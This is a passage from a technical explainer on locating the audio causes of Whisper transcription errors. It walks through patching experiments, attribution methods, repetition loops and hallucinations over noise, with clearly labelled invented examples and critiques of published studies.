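The clean version is the hardest thing to obtain. A second microphone may have recorded the same speech, or, in a laboratory, the researcher can start with a clean recording and add the noise. A noise-removal program is easier to get but may distort the speech, and a new recording of the same sentence will have different timing.

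Features come last because there are so many. With 50 active features per position, as in Aparin and colleagues' autoencoders, a range of 37 positions contains about 1,850 activations. Some will differ between any two recordings and seem to explain the error even though they are unrelated to it.

### A constructed example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Partway through a recording, a speaker says "the invoice came to fifty dollars". Her headset picks up only her voice, while a microphone on the table also picks up a chair scraping across the floor. Whisper transcribes the headset recording correctly but writes "fifteen" instead of "fifty" for the table recording. "Fifty" and "fifteen" are each a single token.

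The previous word, "to", ends at 6.20 s (position 310), and the wrong word ends at 6.64 s (position 332). Adding seven positions on each side gives 303 to 339, which cover 6.06 to 6.80 s, or mel frames 606 to 679. Another 2 seconds on each side makes the search window 4.06 to 8.80 s. The control is the stretch from 10.20 to 10.94 s, where the chair scrapes again about as loudly.

Before swapping any frames, the engineer matches the loudness of the two recordings and applies the same floor to both spectrograms. She then records the probabilities of both words:

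| Input | P("fifty") | P("fifteen") | Log ratio | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table recording | 0.20 | 0.70 | −1.25 | 0% |
| Headset recording | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 100% |
| Table, with headset audio at 6.06–6.80 s | 0.80 | 0.12 | 1.90 | 76% |
| Table, with headset audio at 10.20–10.94 s | 0.22 | 0.68 | −1.13 | 3% |
| Table, with headset audio at 4.06–8.80 s | 0.86 | 0.07 | 2.51 | 91% |
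| Table, with headset vectors at positions 303–339 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 81% |
| Headset, with table audio at 6.06–6.80 s | 0.35 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 18% |

The log ratio is ln(P("fifty") / P("fifteen")), which is positive when Whisper gives "fifty" the higher probability. The last column shows where each result falls between the results for the two original recordings.

Cleaning 0.74 seconds of audio around the word closes 76% of the gap and restores "fifty". The control closes only 3%, so neither the change of microphone nor the joins between the recordings can explain the improvement. Cleaning the whole search window closes another 15 points, so noise near the word also contributed to the error. In the reverse test, shown in the last row, putting the noisy 0.74 seconds into the headset recording is enough to produce "fifteen".

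Inserting all 1,500 headset vectors would always bring back "fifty", because the decoder would then have exactly the input it had for the headset recording. It is more informative to insert only the vectors at the word's own 37 positions. This closes 81% of the gap with the decoder and its text unchanged, so the fault was already present in the encoder's output.

Step 5 also tests locality. If clean vectors at the word had worked much better than clean audio there, most of the damage would have come from sound elsewhere in the window. If they had worked much worse, other positions would have held some of the information about the word. If Whisper had written "fifteen" for the headset recording too, the chair would be an unlikely cause of the error.

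Features become useful only at this point. "Fifteen" ends in *n* and "fifty" doesn't, so the engineer looks at a feature for nasal consonants. Near the end of the word, the feature reaches 1.4 in the table recording and 0.1 in the headset recording. Setting it to its headset values in the table recording raises P("fifty") to 0.42 and lowers P("fifteen") to 0.45. That closes 29% of the gap, but Whisper still writes "fifteen". The feature accounts for part of the error, and it may be responding to a neighbouring sound rather than the one at its peak.

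An autoencoder can introduce its own errors at this stage. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports that replacing large-v3's encoder vectors with autoencoder reconstructions, with no feature changed, raised the WER on LibriSpeech test-clean from 2.11% to an average of 6.55% across the layers tested. The engineer should therefore keep the original vector and add only the difference that the edited feature makes.

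### Searching without a clean recording

Few recordings have a clean version. Perturbation methods don't require one, because they hide parts of the audio and measure how the output changes. Hiding audio shows which sounds the output "fifteen" depended on, while cleaning it shows which damage turned "fifty" into "fifteen".

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, looked for a small set of 32 ms audio slices that would produce the same transcript on their own. They tested three recognisers, none of them Whisper, on 100 recordings. When every word had to stay the same, one of their methods kept 92% of the slices on average. This is unsurprising given such a strict requirement, but it means that explanations of whole transcripts can't be used to trace an error to a moment of audio.

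Explaining one sound at a time works better. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, tested this on a phoneme recogniser, using recordings of 630 speakers reading the same sentence, with phoneme times marked by hand. They started with LIME, which repeatedly hides random segments and fits a linear model to score each segment's effect. The three highest-scoring segments included the true one for 62% of phonemes. Hiding only segments close to one another in each trial raised this to 76%, and switching to fixed 70 ms slices raised it to 96%. The 96% figure overstates the accuracy, because nearly 40% of the true segments overlapped more than one slice and any of those slices counted as a hit.

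Neither of these methods separates the effect of the sound from that of the text already written. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) hides patches of the spectrogram in one set of trials and earlier tokens in another. A patch's score is the average change in the next token's probabilities over all trials that hid the patch. Suppose three trials hide patch B, and one of them also hides a more important patch A. If the changes are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.9, B gets a score of 0.8, mostly because of A. Averaging over many random combinations reduces this problem, so *SPES* uses 20,000 trials for the spectrogram and 2,000 for the text.

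They tested SPES on their own recogniser, partly because smaller models made the experiments practical. The scores were higher inside a word's time span than outside it, but their significance test doesn't show by how much. Audio scores were scattered for punctuation and for "years", which the model often predicted from a number earlier in the text.

SPES needs two changes before it can help trace a wrong word. It rescales the audio scores and the text scores separately to the same mean and spread, which removes most of the information about whether sound or text had the larger effect, so an engineer should compare the scores before this rescaling. The score also counts any shift in the probabilities, even one between two irrelevant words, so the log ratio of the right word's probability to the wrong word's is a better measure.

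Hiding whole words can give a more reliable explanation than hiding finer slices of audio. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained a wav2vec 2.0 classifier nine times with different random seeds and checked whether each explanation method picked out the same fifth of the input in every copy. The copies nearly always made the same predictions, but with fine slices the overlap was mostly below 60%, where chance would give 20%. For LIME it was barely above chance. Agreement was much higher when they hid whole words and the task depended on particular words. Their models did not transcribe speech, but the result is a good reason to hide the whole aligned word before looking for the 20 ms responsible for the error.

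For Whisper itself, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, compared eight methods on large-v3 with LibriSpeech audio. Their own method, LEAF-X, starts from cross-attention. It gives more weight to concentrated heads and to attention weights that affect the token's probability. The table shows five of the eight:

| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Word localisation (higher is better) |
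|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Hiding one stretch at a time | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Raw cross-attention | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.72 |

SHAP averages each part's effect over combinations with other parts. The deletion score measures how quickly Whisper's confidence falls as the highest-scoring audio is removed. This score is presumably the area under a curve. Ranjan and colleagues call it the area over the curve, but a faster fall would make that area larger. Both scores are normalised, and 0.72 does not mean that LEAF-X found 72% of the words.

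The gap between raw cross-attention and hiding one stretch of audio at a time is smaller than the estimated variation between runs. LEAF-X's lead over LIME is more convincing. But LEAF-X converts each encoder position directly to a time in the audio, which relies on the encoder's vectors being local, and the deletion test checks this only indirectly. Ranjan and colleagues describe their scores as proxies that can't prove the highlighted audio is sufficient to cause the output. They also measured localisation against the spoken words, so there is no correct time to compare against for a word that Whisper invented.

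### How far each kind of error allows a trace

| Error | Is there a moment to find? | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise masks a sound | Yes | Clean the sound |
| The speaker mispronounces a word | Yes | Replace it with a standard pronunciation |
| A chunk edge cuts a word | Yes, the edge | Move the edge |
| Whisper leaves out a word | Usually | Align the missing word, then clean its sound |
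| A word fits the context but not the sound | Only in part | Change the earlier text and earlier audio separately |
| A phrase repeats in a loop | Sometimes, where the loop starts | Clean the audio at the first repeat |
| Whisper writes words over noise or silence | Rarely | Substitute other noise |

A mispronounced word has no clean version, so the engineer has to substitute a recording of the word pronounced in the standard way, ideally by the same speaker. The joins or the new length can also change the transcript, so a good control is to splice in a second example of the same mispronunciation. If Whisper still makes the error with the second mispronunciation but not with the standard pronunciation, the pronunciation is the likely cause.

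Errors in words cut off by a chunk edge are easier to diagnose. Moving the edge by half a second puts the whole word inside one chunk without changing the speech. If the right word then appears, the cut probably caused the error.

A deleted word leaves no token to align. Suppose the speaker says "do not sign" and Whisper writes "do sign". The engineer can give the decoder the full phrase, align "not" within it, and compare the probabilities of "not" and "sign" right after "do". If cleaning the audio at "not" raises the word's probability from 0.30 to 0.85, noise there explains the deletion. DTW assigns positions to any word in the text it receives, even one that nobody said, so the alignment doesn't prove that the word is audible. For comparison, the engineer can align and score an absent word, such as "never".

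When a whole sentence is missing from the transcript, the cause may lie outside that sentence's audio. The Muting Whisper attack shows that a short added sound can affect an entire transcript, so the search for the cause should cover the full window.

### A wrong word from clear audio

Some errors occur even when every sound is clear. *Beyond Transcription* tested this with 700 sentences of synthetic speech, each containing a word that sounds like a more likely one. For example, the voice says "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper large-v3 wrote the more likely word in 153 sentences, or 22%.

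The researchers then used patching, which replaces one part's output during a run with its output from another run, in this case a run on white noise. They patched attention and feed-forward parts throughout the encoder and decoder, and checked whether Whisper now wrote the word the voice had said.

| Patched part | Errors corrected, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Any part of the model | 136 (88.9%) |
| A part of the encoder | 130 (85.0%) |
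| A part of the decoder | 126 (82.4%) |

Patching the encoder and patching the decoder could each correct the same 120 errors (130 + 126 − 136 = 120). *Beyond Transcription* concludes that the bias towards likely words originates in the encoder, but that is hard to establish when patching the decoder also corrected most of the errors.

The high totals may also partly reflect the number of attempts. The study appears to count an error as corrected if any patch worked. Large-v3's encoder has 32 layers with two parts each, which gives 64 attempts even without patching individual heads. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of changing a close decision back to the right word, about 86% of the errors (1 − 0.97⁶⁴) would disappear. Real patches are not independent, but the calculation shows why a control matters. Applying the same patches to the 547 other sentences would show how often they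 turn a right word into a wrong one.

A second experiment in *Beyond Transcription* used simple classifiers on the encoder's vectors to distinguish between pairs of word categories. With vectors from the last layer, the classifiers averaged 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the experiment used isolated terms, so it can't show that the encoder uses the rest of a sentence. Similar sounds within a category may also have helped the classifiers, since many country names end in *-ia* and many professions in *-er*.

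Mohebbi and colleagues' tests with French homophones pointed to the decoder instead. Both findings could be right, because those tests used smaller models and choosing a grammatical ending is a different problem from transcribing a surprising noun.

None of the patches isolates a moment, because each one replaced a part's output across the whole input. An engineer can separate the two kinds of context by changing the earlier audio and the earlier text independently. These results are invented:

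| Earlier audio | Earlier text given to the decoder | P("lice") | P("rice") |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| other speech | original | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| original | neutral phrase ending in "white" | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| other speech | neutral phrase ending in "white" | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Changing the text moves the log ratio of "lice" to "rice" by 2.1, while changing the audio moves it by less than 0.4, so the text is mainly responsible for this error. The error can still be located in the recording, at the word "lice", but cleaning the audio there would not help because it was already clear.

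A mismatch between the audio and the text could itself cause decoding errors. Making the same changes before a word that Whisper transcribes correctly would show how large this effect is.

### Repetition loops

Whisper can loop, writing the same phrase over and over. *Beyond Transcription* lists several triggers, including a switch between languages, fragmented or very noisy audio, and speech that is itself repetitive. In one example, a speaker said "hey" ten times and Whisper wrote it hundreds of times.

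The researchers collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tended to produce loops. In each of the 32 decoder layers of large-v3, they replaced a component's output with its output for clean, non-repetitive speech, or set it to zero. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward networks had no measurable effect. Patching cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%.

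Intervening on cross-attention head 13 in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. The figure can't be a share of the 102 recordings, because 79 recordings would be 77.5% and 80 would be 78.4%. It may measure the amount of repeated text, or come from a smaller set. Either way, the effect is striking for one head out of 640. However, *Beyond Transcription* gives no WER for the repaired transcripts, so we can't tell whether Whisper transcribed the speech correctly once it stopped repeating.

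A loop may have a cause in the encoder even though the decoder plays a part in it. In another test, the researchers skipped the encoder's top layers and passed the vectors from an earlier layer to the decoder. With vectors from layer 30 of 32, about 60% of the samples fell into loops. The audio and the decoder were unchanged, so unsuitable encoder vectors can be enough to start a loop. The decoder receives those vectors only through cross-attention, which may be why changing cross-attention works so well.

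To trace a repetition to a moment of audio, the engineer should align only the first repeated phrase. *Beyond Transcription* plots the strength of cross-attention's output during a repetitive sequence. In layer 18, the strength starts high and then declines, which suggests that the decoder gradually loses its connection to the audio. The later repeats would then depend little on the sound at the positions the decoder attends to.

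If cleaning the audio at the first repeat stops the loop, and cleaning the control window does not, the loop can be traced to the audio at that point. For the speaker who said "hey" ten times, a better test is to remove one "hey" at a time. If the loop disappears only after several removals, as it may, the cause is the run of repeats rather than any single "hey".

### Words written over noise or silence

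*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud et al., 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city noise lasting up to 4 seconds each. The model produced text for 99.97% of the clips, and for 55.2% that text was "so". Because thousands of different sounds produced the same word, it would be pointless to search each clip for the 200 ms that sounded like "so".

They then masked the decoder's self-attention heads and measured how many clips still produced text. Masking head 1 alone cut the rate by over 30%. Masking other heads as well had mixed effects:

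| Masked heads | Clips with text (%) | WER, test-clean (%) | WER, test-other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.97 | 2.12 | 4.07 |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03 | 3.80 | 6.07 |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10 | 3.57 | 5.98 |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91 | 15.87 | 21.39 |

"Head 1" probably means more than one head. Large-v3's decoder has 32 layers with 20 self-attention heads each, but *Calm-Whisper* numbers the heads only from 0 to 19, and it later retrained heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer. If its masks also applied to every layer, each number covered 32 heads that share only their index. Masking them one layer at a time would show which ones matter.

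The retraining used 105 hours of noise paired with empty transcripts. It lowered the rate to 15.51% and raised the WER by less than 0.1 points on both LibriSpeech test sets. This is a practical repair, but it identifies parts of the decoder and doesn't show when in the clip the error began.

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* trained linear classifiers on the encoder vectors of Whisper small and large-v3 to predict which noise clips would cause hallucinations. Accuracy rose with depth and was highest in the final layers. Averaged over all layers, the classifiers ranked a clip that caused a hallucination above one that didn't 76% of the time for small and 77% for large-v3, compared with 50% for guessing.

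The study counted a clip as a hallucination if it passed Whisper's built-in filter for non-speech. A clip passes if Whisper gives a probability below 0.6 that it contains no speech, or if the average log-probability of the written tokens is above −1. *Calm-Whisper* counts any text as a hallucination, so the rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

The signal has no time, because the researchers averaged each clip's vectors over all positions before classifying them. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, however, the score of the average equals the average of the scores:

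w · (1/T · Σ_t h_t) + b = 1/T · Σ_t (w · h_t + b)

Here h_t is the vector at position t and T is the number of positions. The same classifier can therefore give a score for every 20 ms without retraining. The scores might peak at a particular sound or stay level. If the average included the padding, 1,300 of the 1,500 positions in a 4-second clip would be silent, and much of the signal might come from the padding. The formula doesn't apply to the autoencoder features, because the study averaged each feature only over the positions where it was active.

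The study also changed a few autoencoder features in the final encoder layer, at every position. Changing 25 features in small reduced the hallucination rate from 72.63% to 14.11%, and changing 10 in large-v3 reduced it from 86.88% to 29.03%. On LibriSpeech test-clean, the WER rose from 3.50% to 4.45% for small and from 2.11% to 2.38% for large-v3. Accuracy on Chinese dropped far more, and large-v3's character error rate on one test set rose from 9.29% to 42.87%.

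*Beyond Transcription* looked for warning signs in the decoder of large-v3 instead. Classifiers using the decoder's state at the final token separated speech from non-speech perfectly in layers 10 to 28, even though the study focused on noise clips for which Whisper wrote coherent words. Another classifier separated LibriSpeech test-clean recordings with no errors from those with the highest WER, reaching 93.4% accuracy at layer 22. The study calls this hallucination prediction, but Whisper seldom invents text for such clear speech, so the classifier was probably detecting ordinary mistakes.

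A signal at the final token is available only when the transcript is complete, and it describes the whole transcript. A classifier trained on the state at every token could show where in the text the error begins, and aligning the text with the audio could then give a rough time.

When Whisper invents a sentence in a pause between two spoken sentences, the simplest test is to replace the pause with several other stretches of background noise of the same length. If the invented sentence disappears every time, something in the original pause probably triggered it, and the engineer can replace smaller and smaller pieces of that pause to find the sound. If Whisper invents a new sentence each time, the lack of speech is a better explanation than any sound in the pause.
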